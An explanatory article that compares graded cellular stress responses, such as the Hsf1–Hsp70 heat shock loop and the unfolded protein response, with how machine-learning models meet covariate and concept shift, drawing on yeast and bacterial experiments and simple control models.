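# Graded stress responses in cells as a model for AI systems under distribution shift

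## What is a graded stress response, and what is distribution shift?

A graded stress response is a reaction to damage or threat whose size rises with the size of the problem. Living cells have several, and the best known deal with damaged proteins. A cell makes more repair machinery as the damage grows and less once repair succeeds. If repair fails, the cell may kill itself in an orderly process called apoptosis. Distribution shift, a term from machine learning, is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It is common, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). In both cases, a system meets conditions outside its working range, often with nobody there to point out what has gone wrong.

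### Proteins and their upkeep

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a cell. Each begins as a chain of amino acids, small molecules that the cell links in an order set by a gene. The chain then folds into a three-dimensional shape, which the protein needs to function. In the 1960s the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme, ribonuclease A, could refold by itself, which led to the principle that a chain's sequence determines its shape. Folding correctly is harder in a living cell. Kuzu, Granerud and Saatcioglu (2025), in *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis*, point to molecular crowding, body temperature and the speed at which cells build new chains, all of which raise the risk of misfolding. A chain may also contain a mutation or an error made while the cell was building it. Heat, oxidising chemicals and a shortage of nutrients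 can make correctly folded proteins lose their shape.

A misfolded protein has lost, or never reached, the shape it needs to work, and it may clump with other proteins. Cells can correct brief misfolding, but persistent misfolding can produce clumps that are toxic in themselves or that trap essential proteins, according to *Protein Misfolding and Aggregation as a Mechanistic Link Between Chronic Pain*. Such clumps are a feature of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Proteostasis is the process by which a cell keeps its proteins in working shape and number. It includes making, folding, transporting and destroying proteins, and anything that threatens it is called proteotoxic stress.

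Chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold or refold, do much of this upkeep. The main one here is Hsp70, which is actually a family of closely related proteins. According to Kuzu and colleagues, Hsp70 makes up as much as 5 per cent of all the protein in a cell even in normal conditions. It binds to water-repelling stretches of a protein chain, which are usually buried inside a finished protein and would otherwise stick to one another. It then releases the chain, which has another chance to fold. ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, powers this cycle.

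Some chains never fold correctly, and Hsp70 cannot distinguish these from chains that can be repaired. Another protein, CHIP, attaches at random to Hsp70 while it is holding a chain, and marks the chain for destruction. Kuzu and colleagues give estimates that CHIP is attached to only about 1 to 10 per cent of Hsp70 complexes at any moment, so a chain that folds quickly will probably have left before CHIP arrives. A chain that keeps misfolding stays bound for longer and is more likely to be marked, so chains are sorted by how long they stay bound, without any component having to detect which ones can be repaired.

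When misfolded proteins build up in a cell's main compartment, the cell makes more chaperones. This is called the heat shock response. The unfolded protein response is the corresponding programme for the endoplasmic reticulum, where the cell folds proteins destined for its membranes or for export. "Hsp" stands for heat shock protein, but the name is a historical accident. *Chaperone-mediated remodelling of mutant huntingtin* points out that cells can make most chaperones without stress.

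### Feedback and the idea of stress

Proteostasis is one case of homeostasis, which means keeping an internal condition within limits while outside conditions vary. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s to describe the steadiness of conditions such as body temperature and blood sugar. Homeostasis usually works through negative feedback, in which a departure from the normal state triggers a process that reduces the departure.

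A thermostatic radiator valve is an everyday example of a graded response. It contains a capsule of wax or liquid that expands with warmth and pushes the valve shut, so the colder the room, the wider the valve opens. The response is also self-limiting, meaning that its effects reduce the signal that drives it, because the heat from the radiator closes the valve. A simple wall thermostat is switch-like and turns the boiler fully on or fully off. It might start the boiler when the room is one degree short of 20 °C and stop it only when the shortfall has gone. The threshold shortfall is therefore lower for switching off than for switching on. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it keeps the boiler from switching rapidly on and off around a single temperature.

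Purely graded control has a weakness, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose the radiator gives *k* watts for every degree by which the room falls short of its setting, and the room loses *c* watts for every degree by which it is warmer than outdoors. The temperature *T* settles where gain equals loss:

*k* × (setting − *T*) = *c* × (*T* − outdoor temperature)

With a setting of 20 °C, an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, *k* = 300 and *c* = 100, the room settles at 15 °C. Tripling *k* raises this to 18 °C. The response reduces a lasting disturbance but doesn't cancel it, because the valve stays open only while the room is below its setting. A designer can't raise *k* without limit, because heat takes time to spread through a room and a strong response to an out-of-date reading overshoots.

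A response can also look graded in a tissue but not in its individual cells. If each of a thousand cells reacts all-or-nothing, but at its own threshold, the tissue's overall response rises smoothly as stress increases.

The idea of stress entered physiology chiefly through Hans Selye, an endocrinologist in Montreal, who reported in 1936 that rats developed much the same bodily changes after cold, surgical injury, forced exercise or poisoning. *The evolution of the concept of stress* (Lu, Wei and Li, 2021) reviews how the concept developed. *Chaperonin in health and disease* briefly recounts the accident that began the study of stress in cells. The Italian geneticist Ferruccio Ritossa was studying chromosomes from the salivary glands of fruit flies, on which very active genes form swellings called puffs. Somebody in the laboratory changed the temperature of his incubator, and a new pattern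 of puffs appeared. Ritossa repeated the experiment with controls and published it in 1962. A short spell at 37 °C produced nine new puffs, which shrank again as soon as the heat ended. Many different chemicals produced the same puffs, which suggests that the cells were not reacting to temperature alone. Researchers discovered the proteins that these genes encode in 1974, also in fruit flies.

Biologists still disagree about what stress is. The word can mean a harmful condition, the reaction to it, or the state of the organism in between. In *What Is Stress?*, Del Giudice, Buck and colleagues (2018) define it using control theory, the mathematics of feedback. On their definition, stress occurs when a biological control system detects that it is failing to control something that matters for survival and reproduction. This covers single cells as well as whole animals. It also means that the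 stress is a failing effort to keep proteins folded, for example, rather than the hot day itself. They also argue that control theory implies basic trade-offs in the design of any stress response. The radiator faces a simple trade-off of this kind, because it must either settle short of its setting or risk overshooting.

### When the data change

An office building has a thermometer and a light sensor on its roof. From June to August, a model learns to estimate the indoor temperature from the two roof readings. In January, the owner is still using the model.

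Statisticians treat the training data as draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X stands for the inputs (the roof readings) and Y for the answer (the indoor temperature). The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often each combination of readings occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each indoor temperature is given a particular combination. Distribution shift can come from a change in either factor.

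In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but their relation to the answer stays the same. The building's readings are colder and darker in January than in July. If it had no heating, its walls and windows would pass heat much as they did in July, so only P(X) would have changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The causes it lists include blurred cameras, heavier fog than the designers expected, and a car designed for American roads being driven in Britain.

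In concept shift, the relation itself changes. The office does have heating, but it was off all summer. A roof reading of 12 °C on an August night meant that the building was slowly cooling. On a January afternoon, the heating keeps the building at a steady 21 °C at the same roof reading, so the model's summer answer is wrong. *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of models that predict temperatures inside buildings, likewise attributes indoor temperature in winter mostly to heating control and in summer to the weather. The researchers kept updating their models, which predicted better in winter than in summer across eight buildings, so winter is not inherently harder to predict. The office model fails because it applies the relation it learned in summer to winter.

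The line between the two kinds of shift depends on what the sensors record. If an engineer adds the boiler's state to the inputs, the changed relation becomes a new input, "boiler on", that was absent from the training data. Even careful work can misclassify a shift. Hodge and colleagues list confusing Celsius with Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift, but after such a mix-up the same number corresponds to a different true temperature, which by their own definition is a change in the relation. Sensors also age. *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes gradual drift, in which the relation between a cheap sensor's reading and the true value slowly changes, from abrupt changes such as the opening of a door or window.

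A model that sorts its inputs into categories can also meet new classes, which are inputs that fit none of those categories. Suppose the office model also labels the state of the building as "closed up", "windows open" or "sun-heated". In January the right label is often "boiler-heated", which is not on the list, and a classifier that cannot decline to answer will pick one of the other three. Authors use different names for this case. Hodge and colleagues class it as label shift, a term that in stricter use means only that known classes occur in new proportions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives new classes as an example of feature shift, its other name for covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift, which people in computer vision often use interchangeably with concept shift, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution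 Data* (2025).

Distribution shift also affects real systems. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a model that classifies the posture of cattle from sensor data and did worse on recordings from a later year. To measure how much the data had changed, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell 2024 recordings from 2025 ones. It scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In medicine, a set of patients drawn mostly from one season can bias a model. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing such shifts, warns that performance can rise and fall with the seasons.

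Shifts differ in size as well as in kind. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) distinguishes near shift, where the inputs differ only slightly from the training inputs, from far shift, where they differ a lot. A cool September is a near shift for the office model, because its training data include similar readings from August nights, though fewer of them. A January morning at −10 °C is a far shift, because no summer reading came close to that temperature, so the training data contain no evidence about the right answer there.

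Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, make this last point precise. Earlier theory bounded a model's error in use by a sum of three terms:

error in use ≤ error in training + distance between the two sets of inputs + change in the input–answer relation

The third term compares the old relation with the new one at the same inputs and takes an average. At −10 °C there is no old relation to compare with. Any value assumed for it is consistent with the training data, so the term is arbitrary, and more data of the same kind will not settle it. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing each training input with inputs from the new data, mostly nearby ones, so that the total movement is as small as possible, and then comparing the answers across each pair. The resulting quantity is well defined even with no overlap, and researchers can estimate it from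 labelled samples. It measures something slightly different, though, because it compares a January reading with the nearest August reading, which may still be far from it.

Where the training data give no guidance, the output depends on how the model extends what it learned. A straight-line model of the office would carry its summer trend down to −10 °C, while a decision tree, which sorts readings into ranges, would repeat its answer for the coldest August night. The two could have scored equally well in August, so a good test score from the summer gives little assurance about the winter. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) finds this kind of disagreement between models in a real case. Models that use sensor data to measure temperature perform similarly in standard tests but diverge systematically under shift.

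A model in use normally receives inputs without the true answers. The office system could detect at once that the roof readings have changed, but detecting a change in how those readings relate to the indoor temperature would require a thermometer indoors.

### Five questions for cell and machine

A comparison between the cell's response to misfolded proteins and a model's response to distribution shift can proceed by five questions.

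1. What does the system sense? A cell can react to the damage, or to the heat that caused it. A model might react to strange inputs or to signs of its own errors, and strange inputs do not always produce errors.
2. How does the response scale? It may grow with the problem, like the flow through the radiator valve, or jump from nothing to everything at a threshold.
3. How does it end? A response can subside because repair has removed its cause. It can also stop on a timer or at somebody's command, whether or not the problem has gone.
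4. When does the system give up? Beyond some point repair costs more than it saves, and the system needs a way to recognise that point.
5. What happens to the larger whole? The death of one cell may protect the body, while the death of too many destroys an organ. A driving model that shuts down at speed leaves a moving car behind it.

An analogy like this can suggest a design, but it cannot show that the design works. The radiator valve and the cell both use negative feedback, but the survival of cells in a fever is not evidence about radiators. If a model has an alarm based on the cellular stress response, researchers still need to test that alarm on shifted data and compare it with simpler ones.

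## How does a cell detect misfolded proteins and scale its response?

A cell has no component that counts its misfolded proteins. It detects them indirectly, through the shortage of free Hsp70 that they cause. The other main component is Hsf1 (heat shock factor 1), a protein that switches on genes by attaching to the DNA beside them. The genes it controls include those for Hsp70 and several other chaperones. Hsp70 can bind either Hsf1 or a misfolded protein, and this competition drives the heat shock response in four steps:

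1. In an unstressed cell there is Hsp70 to spare. Some of it binds Hsf1 and keeps it inactive.
2. Heat makes proteins misfold. They bind Hsp70, which leaves less of it for Hsf1.
3. Free Hsf1 attaches to DNA in groups of three and switches on the chaperone genes, so the cell makes more Hsp70.
4. The enlarged stock of Hsp70 deals with the misfolded proteins. Once there is a surplus again, Hsp70 binds Hsf1 and production falls.

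Biologists call this the chaperone titration model. In chemistry, a titration adds one substance until it has used up another, and here misfolded proteins use up the free Hsp70. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Modeling the Heat-Shock Response* (Ranawade, Sharma and Levine, 2022) reports that the loop appears in some form in all species studied, from bacteria to mammals.

The loop's response depends on load relative to capacity, so the same amount of misfolded protein produces a larger response in a cell with little Hsp70 than in one with plenty. Several of the models that Ranawade and colleagues review suggest that a cell's normal chaperone stock sets the threshold for the response, because that stock can handle milder stress unaided. Chaperones left over from one heat shock can also be enough to handle a second, which then produces a different response. The loop is self-limiting because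 refolding reduces the load and new Hsp70 adds capacity.

### A model in two equations

Ranawade and colleagues write the loop as two equations. Let *p* be the concentration of free Hsp70 and *f* the concentration of free, active Hsf1. The total amount of Hsf1, *f*tot, stays constant, so *f*tot − *f* is the amount bound to Hsp70.

d*p*/d*t* = α(*f*) + *u*(*f*tot − *f*) − *b f p* − λ*p* − φ*p*

d*f*/d*t* = *u*(*f*tot − *f*) − *b f p*

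The term α(*f*) is the production of new Hsp70, which rises with the amount of active Hsf1. Hsp70 and Hsf1 separate at rate *u* and bind at rate *b*. The cell loses chaperones through normal breakdown at rate λ. Misfolded proteins take up free chaperones at rate φ, which is the only part of the model that stress affects directly.

At a steady state neither concentration changes. Setting the second equation to zero, and writing *K* for the ratio *u*/*b*, gives the active share of Hsf1:

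*f* / *f*tot = *K* / (*K* + *p*)

The binding and separation terms then cancel in the first equation, so production must equal losses: α(*f*) = (λ + φ)*p*. The model leaves the form of α open. The simplest choice is that production is proportional to active Hsf1, or α(*f*) = *a f*, which gives

*p*(*K* + *p*) = *a f*tot *K* / (λ + φ)

The table shows where the system settles at three levels of stress when *K* = 1, λ = 1 and *a f*tot *K* = 110, in arbitrary units. The last column shows what would happen if production stayed at its unstressed rate.

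| Stress (φ) | Free Hsp70 (*p*) | Active share of Hsf1 | Hsp70 production | Free Hsp70 with fixed production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9% | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 19% | 21 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 26% | 29 | 1 |

The response is graded because more stress leaves less free Hsp70 and a larger share of Hsf1 active. Like the radiator valve, it corrects only part of the disturbance. Production nearly triples at the highest stress, but free Hsp70 stays well below its normal level. Once the cell has cleared its misfolded proteins, φ returns to zero, free Hsp70 climbs back to 10 and the active share of Hsf1 drops to 9 per cent, so the response subsides without a timer or a separate "all clear" signal.

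With realistic proportions of Hsf1 and Hsp70, this model responds more slowly than real cells do. Ranawade and colleagues attribute this to general oversimplification, but the equations suggest a more specific reason. Because λ is set to 1, the model measures time in chaperone lifetimes. With φ at 4, free Hsp70 declines over roughly a fifth of a lifetime, which would be two hours if a chaperone lasted ten hours. In yeast, Hsp70 separates from Hsf1 within five minutes. A larger φ would speed up the model, but φ also determines the steady state, so increasing it would cause a severe and lasting shortage of free Hsp70. In a heated cell, a burst of misfolded protein can occupy the free Hsp70 almost at once, and the shortage then eases as the cell makes more.

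*Dynamic control of Hsf1 during heat shock* (Zheng, Krakowiak et al., 2016) includes such a burst in a larger model. The model's six equations track misfolded proteins as a separate quantity, and a shift to 39 °C adds about ten units of them to a cell with one unit of free Hsp70. They bind the free Hsp70 in a fraction of a second, and with the chosen rates, half the bound Hsf1 is released in about 15 seconds. Hsp70 production also rises more steeply with free Hsf1 than in the simple model. Because Hsf1 acts in groups of three, doubling a small amount of free Hsf1 multiplies production by nearly eight.

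### Testing the loop in yeast

Biologists had proposed the titration model long before they had direct evidence that a chaperone leaves Hsf1 during heat shock and later returns. To test this, Zheng and colleagues moved yeast from 25 °C to 39 °C, pulled Hsf1 out of the cells at intervals and identified the proteins attached to it. Before the heat shock, the chaperone Hsp70 was the only protein attached in all three repeats. After five minutes, it was missing from two of them and scarce in the third. It was attached again at the later time points, while the cells were still at 39 °C.

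The researchers then tuned their model to this result. They tried about 700,000 combinations of parameters and looked for those in which at least 90 per cent of the Hsf1–Hsp70 pairs separated within five minutes and at least 90 per cent had rejoined within an hour. The model's agreement with that experiment is therefore no evidence in its favour. A better test used a decoy, a version of Hsf1 that lacked the parts that attach to DNA and form groups of three, so it could not switch on any gene itself. The model predicted that the decoy would still activate the cell's own Hsf1 by occupying Hsp70.

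The researchers measured Hsf1 activity by giving the yeast a fluorescent protein gene that Hsf1 switches on. In unheated cells, fluorescence increased as the cells made more decoy. A control protein without the Hsf1 parts had only a modest effect. The decoy did not form clumps, which suggests that it wasn't acting merely as another misfolded protein. *A model for handling cell stress* (Le Breton and Mayer, 2016), a commentary on the study, called these data the strongest evidence so far for the titration model.

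Zheng and colleagues also showed that, in yeast, the phosphate groups cells attach to Hsf1 during heat shock change how strongly it drives its genes, while Hsp70 controls whether it is free to do so. Many biologists had believed that the phosphate groups activated Hsf1. But when the researchers removed 152 of the 153 places where one might attach, heat still raised the reporter to 75 per cent of its normal level. A different version of Hsf1, built to imitate permanent phosphate groups at 116 places, was seven times as active as normal Hsf1 without any heat, and heat raised its activity further. The phosphate groups also arrived late. Their number peaked about 20 minutes into the heat shock and stayed high for at least two hours, which prolonged the response after Hsp70 had returned.

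In *Hsf1 and Hsp70 constitute a two-component feedback loop*, Krakowiak, Zheng and colleagues (2018) tested how the response ends by cutting the loop between the two proteins. They deleted all four yeast genes for the Hsp70 of the cell's main compartment and inserted two copies of one of them under a promoter that Hsf1 does not affect. These cells had a steady supply of Hsp70 but could not make more in response to heat. At 39 °C, their reporter at first rose exactly as in normal cells, but it kept rising after the response in normal cells had died down.

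Hsf1 might have stayed active because the altered cells had failed to repair the damage. To check, the researchers attached a fluorescent label to Hsp104, a protein that gathers on clumps and helps dissolve them. The clumps appeared and dissolved at the same speed in both kinds of cell, so Hsf1 had stayed active after the visible damage was gone.

This result complicates the idea that repair alone removes the signal. If the misfolded proteins had all disappeared, the existing Hsp70 should have been free to bind Hsf1 again. Krakowiak and colleagues conclude that yeast needs newly made Hsp70 to switch Hsf1 off. They also note that Hsp104 may not recognise every kind of misfolded protein, so some could have remained undetected while the heat lasted. Their model can't be used to choose between these explanations because it includes almost no repair. At the repair rate in the model, Hsp70 would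 take nearly three years to clear half the misfolded proteins bound to it. The simulated response ends only because the cell makes enough Hsp70 to bind all the misfolded proteins with some left over. The experiment also showed that the feedback was too strong in the first version of the model, and the researchers had to reduce one parameter to a fifth of its original value to match the timing.

The loop works only if Hsp70 binds Hsf1 weakly. Yeast has more than 500 molecules of Hsp70 for each molecule of Hsf1, so with a tight bond there would nearly always be enough Hsp70 to keep Hsf1 inactive. Krakowiak and colleagues found the site on Hsf1 that Hsp70 binds and measured fairly weak binding, with a dissociation constant of 9 micromolar (the Hsp70 concentration at which half the sites would be occupied). Removing the site made Hsf1 more active in unstressed cells and slower to switch off after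 heat. Adding two more copies of the site had the opposite effects. The strength of this bond, which *K* represents in the two-equation model, thus affects both the resting level of the response and its duration.

### Which proteins draw Hsp70 away?

In yeast, newly made proteins seem to matter most for triggering the heat shock response, though heat could in principle misfold any protein in the cell. Masser, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Cytoplasmic protein misfolding titrates Hsp70 to activate nuclear Hsf1*, used a drug to stop yeast from making proteins just before a 15-minute heat shock at 37 °C. This reduced the activity of a heat-responsive Hsp70 gene, measured by its messenger RNA (the working copy of a gene), to a quarter of its usual level. Starving the cells of an amino acid they needed to make proteins reduced it to a fifth. The researchers also activated Hsf1 in unheated cells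 by feeding them a faulty substitute for the amino acid proline that makes new proteins misfold.

The same study measured how far Hsp70 is diverted. The researchers built a light-sensitive component into the part of Hsp70 that grips other proteins, so that a flash of ultraviolet light would fasten it to whatever it held. Three minutes at 43 °C reduced the amount of Hsf1 they caught this way by 77 per cent. In a separate test, after half an hour at 37 °C, only 47 per cent of the Hsp70 that had been dissolved was still in solution, and the rest had joined the clumps.

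Since 2019, researchers have shifted their attention to newly made ribosomal proteins. These are components of ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, which the cell assembles in a part of the nucleus called the nucleolus. Heat stops this assembly, but the cell keeps making ribosomal proteins. These "orphan" proteins have nothing to attach to and gather at the edge of the nucleolus, where they attract Hsp70 and its helper Sis1. The review *Transcriptional condensates and the nuclear pore complex regulate gene expression* (2025) contrasts this account with the older view that toxic clumps of heat-damaged protein trigger the response. In the newer account, the clusters of orphan proteins are adaptive and specific to the kind of stress. The competition for Hsp70 is the same in both accounts, but in the newer one the proteins that start the response need not be damaged.

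A signal that depends on newly made proteins weakens under severe stress, because cells stop making them. According to *Preserve or destroy* (2024), a review of research on orphan proteins, the yeast heat shock response is strongest at 39 °C. At higher temperatures, the cell shuts down protein production and the response shrinks, even though the danger is greater. At 50 °C, yeast cells die within minutes. A weak response can therefore mean either mild stress or stress severe enough to disable the signal.

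### How graded is the response?

Yeast scales its response within a range of temperatures. Zheng and colleagues moved cells from 25 °C to 35, 39 or 43 °C and found that the reporter's final brightness depended on the temperature. They reported the brightness of the median cell, which helps to distinguish a graded response from a mixture of cells that are either fully on or fully off, because the median of such a mixture could only jump from one level to the other.

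The response can also widen to involve more genes. Masser and colleagues studied mutant yeast without Fes1, a protein that frees Hsp70 from persistently misfolded proteins. After heat shock, only 13 per cent of the mutants' originally dissolved Hsp70 remained in solution. One Hsp70 gene became 310 times as active, compared with 30 times in normal cells, and the activity of 860 additional genes changed. The researchers suggest that when Hsp70 is this scarce, enough Hsf1 is free to attach even to genes that bind it weakly. Normal cells switched on a marker gene for this wider response at 45 °C but not at 37 °C. However, this result comes from a single gene and is hard to reconcile with the finding that the overall response shrinks above 39 °C.

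Across different kinds of stress, the response looks more like a threshold. Dyer, Krystosek and colleagues (2026), in *Chaperone condensates buffer the heat shock response against pleiotropic inputs*, exposed yeast to heat and four chemical stresses: arsenite, strong salt, the faulty proline substitute and a drug that blocks ribosome assembly. All five made Sis1 cluster, a sign that the stress was occupying chaperones. Heat strongly activated the genes that Hsf1 controls, arsenite activated them moderately, and the other three did not activate them significantly.

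Dyer and colleagues propose that spare chaperones act as a buffer, absorbing some stress before Hsf1 comes free. When they tested this by removing Sis1 from the nucleus, heat shock gene activity rose in unstressed cells and under all four chemical stresses, but not under heat, which had apparently already exhausted the buffer. They suggest that arsenite may have a stronger effect because it reacts with Hsp70 and disables it, which would reduce the cell's capacity as well as adding to its load.

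Such conclusions depend on how Hsf1 activity is measured, as the proline substitute shows. It activated Hsf1 in the 2019 experiments but had little effect on the cell's own heat shock genes in 2026, even though Dyer and colleagues found that it strongly activated a fluorescent reporter of Hsf1 activity. The reporter protein lasts a long time and accumulates, so even brief or weak activation can produce a bright signal. Dyer and colleagues also measured the response to each stress at only one time, so they may have missed an early peak. The earlier reporter experiments remain good evidence about the direction of the effects but may overstate their size.

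A stress response can have a threshold and still be graded above it. The models that Ranawade and colleagues review generally predict a small response below some level of stress and a much larger one above it. One model of mammalian cells has three temperature ranges, with boundaries at 42 °C and 44 °C. The thresholds also depend on how long the heat lasts and how quickly the temperature rises. In a model of a green alga, gradual warming did not trigger the response, but a sudden rise to a higher temperature did. However, that model uses a different sensor instead of competition for Hsp70.

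### Bacteria add a thermometer

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a version of the same loop. Sigma-32, its counterpart to Hsf1, attaches to the enzyme that copies genes and directs it to the heat shock genes. DnaK, the bacterial form of Hsp70, binds sigma-32 and keeps it from the enzyme. As in yeast, misfolded proteins draw the chaperone away from sigma-32.

*E. coli* has two further controls. In the first, DnaK helps deliver sigma-32 to FtsH, an enzyme that cuts up proteins and destroys half of the sigma-32 in about a minute. When DnaK is bound to other proteins, sigma-32 survives longer. The second is an RNA thermometer. At low temperatures, the messenger RNA for sigma-32 folds back on itself and covers the site where protein production begins. Heat melts the fold, and the cell makes more sigma-32 whether or not any protein has misfolded.

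Engineers call this feedforward control. *Biological Prescience* (2021), a review of anticipation in living things, explains that a feedforward controller adjusts for an expected error before it occurs, whereas a feedback controller acts only afterward. A driver who presses the accelerator on seeing a hill, before the speedometer drops, is using feedforward. A machine-learning model would be using feedforward if it reacted to unusual inputs, and feedback if it reacted to signs of its own mistakes.

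*Thermodynamics of Heat Shock Response* (Arnvig, Pedersen and Sneppen, 1999) reports how fast *E. coli* made the chaperone DnaK after being warmed by 7 °C from various starting temperatures. A shift from 30 °C to 37 °C raised production about sixfold within roughly five minutes, after which it fell back. When the bacteria started from well below 23 °C, the same amount of warming reduced production. Many proteins are most stable at some temperature between 10 °C and 30 °C and less stable above or below it, so warming a cold cell can make its proteins more stable and reduce its need for chaperones. A sensor of protein folding could therefore explain the reversal, whereas a sensor that simply increased production with temperature could not.

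To investigate why the bacterium needs three controls, El-Samad, Kurata and colleagues (2005), in *Surviving heat shock*, simulated the whole circuit with 31 equations. They started with the RNA thermometer alone and added the other parts one at a time, adjusting each version to match the real bacterium at low temperature.

The thermometer alone kept proteins folded acceptably well, but it could not correct itself. Any change in the rate of chaperone production caused a corresponding change in the number of chaperones, even at normal temperatures. The cell also made far more chaperones at high temperature than it needed. When the researchers let DnaK bind sigma-32, the number of chaperones became much less sensitive to such changes, and the cell kept about as many proteins folded with fewer chaperones. Making fewer matters because heat shock proteins make up about 2 per cent of the bacterium's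 protein at 30 °C and 20 to 25 per cent at 46 °C.

Controlled destruction of sigma-32 made recovery faster and reduced random variation. In simulations with an average of about 8,950 DnaK molecules per cell, the standard deviation was 1,500 with controlled destruction and 2,700 when sigma-32 broke down at a constant rate. When the researchers disabled the thermometer but left both feedback controls in place, the cell made too few chaperones, and its proteins recovered less fully and slightly later. Adjusting the feedback could make up for the loss, but only if the cell made extra protein at normal temperatures. *Module-Based Analysis of Robustness Tradeoffs in the Heat Shock Response System* (2006) reports similar results from deleting parts of a simulated circuit. Feedforward alone could not give a reliable response, while feedback added reliability but limited how many chaperones the cell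 could make.

Feedforward that is too strong can slow recovery. Chauhan, Das and Sharma (2026), in *Synergies and trade-offs in the heat shock response mechanism*, simulated the same three controls at different strengths and measured how long the cell took to restore folded proteins to 97 per cent of their earlier level. With rates estimated for real *E. coli*, this took 3.1 minutes. Strengthening the thermometer's effect cut it to 2.4 minutes. Beyond that point, the cell had more chaperones but recovered more slowly, because surplus sigma-32 bound chaperones before they could reach misfolded proteins. In an extended version of the model, this slowdown disappeared when the stress was much milder. These results are predictions from simulations, and the evidence that real *E. coli* is near the best compromise comes from the same model.

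Animal cells may also combine the two kinds of sensing. Their Hsf1, unlike yeast's, exists as single molecules until stress makes it form groups of three. Le Breton and Mayer describe a model that competes with the titration model. In it, heat causes this change directly, without any shortage of chaperones. Dyer and colleagues cite experiments in which purified human Hsf1 formed these groups of three near heat shock temperatures. When Le Breton and Mayer wrote, it was still unclear how this direct effect combines with the control by chaperones.

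The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* senses temperature partly through its nervous system. Ranawade and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers destroyed two temperature-sensing nerve cells and followed the heat shock response in the worm's gut. A model of the gut cells reproduced the result only with an additional delay between the appearance of misfolded proteins and the start of the response. The nerve cells seem to make the gut more sensitive to misfolded proteins, so it responds sooner.

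## How does a cell choose between repair and death?

The loop between Hsf1 and Hsp70 adds chaperones when proteins misfold, but it has no step that triggers cell death. The unfolded protein response serves the endoplasmic reticulum (ER), which about a third of the cell's proteins pass through. The same signals that start repair there can also kill the cell if the stress continues.

### Three sensors in one membrane

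Three proteins in the ER's membrane, called PERK, IRE1 and ATF6, act as sensors. Each has one end inside the ER and the other in the cell's main compartment. According to *Unfolded Protein Response at the Crossroads* (Gawlak-Socka, Kowalczyk and Wiktorowska-Owczarek, 2026), a chaperone called BiP keeps all three inactive in an unstressed cell. BiP is the ER's own version of Hsp70, and misfolded proteins draw it away from the sensors much as they draw Hsp70 away from Hsf1. The sensors then do different things:

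- PERK slows the production of most proteins within minutes, so fewer new chains enter the ER.
- IRE1 cuts a short piece out of one messenger RNA, XBP1. From the shortened version the cell makes a protein that switches on genes for chaperones and for the disposal of misfolded proteins. IRE1 also destroys some other messenger RNAs, which further reduces the ER's load.
- ATF6 moves to the Golgi apparatus, the next compartment on the way out of the cell. Enzymes there cut off a fragment that enters the nucleus and switches on more chaperone genes.

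The 2026 review *Endoplasmic reticulum and Golgi stress signaling-mediated regulation of protein secretion* reports that researchers still debate how the sensors become active. Losing BiP may not be the only trigger. *The Structure, Activation and Signaling of IRE1 and Its Role* (Siwecka, Rozpędek-Kamińska and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that misfolded proteins also bind IRE1 directly. An abnormal mix of fats in the ER membrane can activate IRE1 too, so an active sensor does not always mean that proteins have misfolded.

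The response can grow by activating more branches. Siwecka and colleagues describe a proposal in which ATF6 alone deals with low stress, IRE1 joins it at medium to high stress, and extreme stress triggers repeated rounds of XBP1 production. ATF6 can act first because the cell already has a stock of it that only needs cutting, whereas the XBP1 protein has to be built from scratch. ATF6 also raises the amount of XBP1 messenger RNA, and without that increase, IRE1 has little to cut.

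### Slowing production and starting it again

PERK slows protein production by attaching a phosphate group to eIF2, a protein complex the cell needs to begin each new protein chain. Another protein has to recharge eIF2 after each start, but the altered eIF2 blocks that protein, so the cell begins fewer chains.

A few messenger RNAs yield more protein under these conditions. They begin with short decoy sequences that usually make the ribosome stop early, but the ribosome is more likely to skip them when charged eIF2 is scarce. One of these messenger RNAs encodes ATF4, a protein that switches on many repair genes. ATF4 also switches on the gene for GADD34, which reverses the slowdown by guiding an enzyme to eIF2 to remove the phosphate.

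*The PPP1R15 Family of eIF2-alpha Phosphatase Targeting Subunits (GADD34 and CReP)* (Hicks, Giresh and colleagues, 2023) gives a timetable for the recovery of protein production during stress. In the first 30 to 60 minutes, protein production is low and the cell has little GADD34. By about four hours, GADD34 has increased considerably and the cell is making more chaperones. By eight hours, protein production has almost fully recovered. In cells without GADD34, eIF2 still carries extra phosphate at eight hours, and protein production has recovered only moderately after a full day.

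It is hard to tell from such experiments whether production restarts because repair has succeeded or just because time has passed, because the drugs that biologists use to stress the ER also cause lasting damage. *Optogenetic control of the integrated stress response reveals proportional encoding* (Batjargal, Zappa and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using light. PKR is a sensor of viral RNA that attaches a phosphate to eIF2 at the same place as PERK does. PERK, PKR and two similar sensors form a wider network, the integrated stress response. The researchers replaced the part of PKR that detects RNA with a light-sensitive protein, so that blue light activated PKR in human brain tumour cells without damaging them.

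Brighter light produced proportionally more phosphorylated eIF2 but didn't change the timing. The amount peaked within half an hour and was back down by four hours, although the light was still on. This part of the response subsides even when its cause persists, unlike the radiator valve, which stays open as long as the room is cold.

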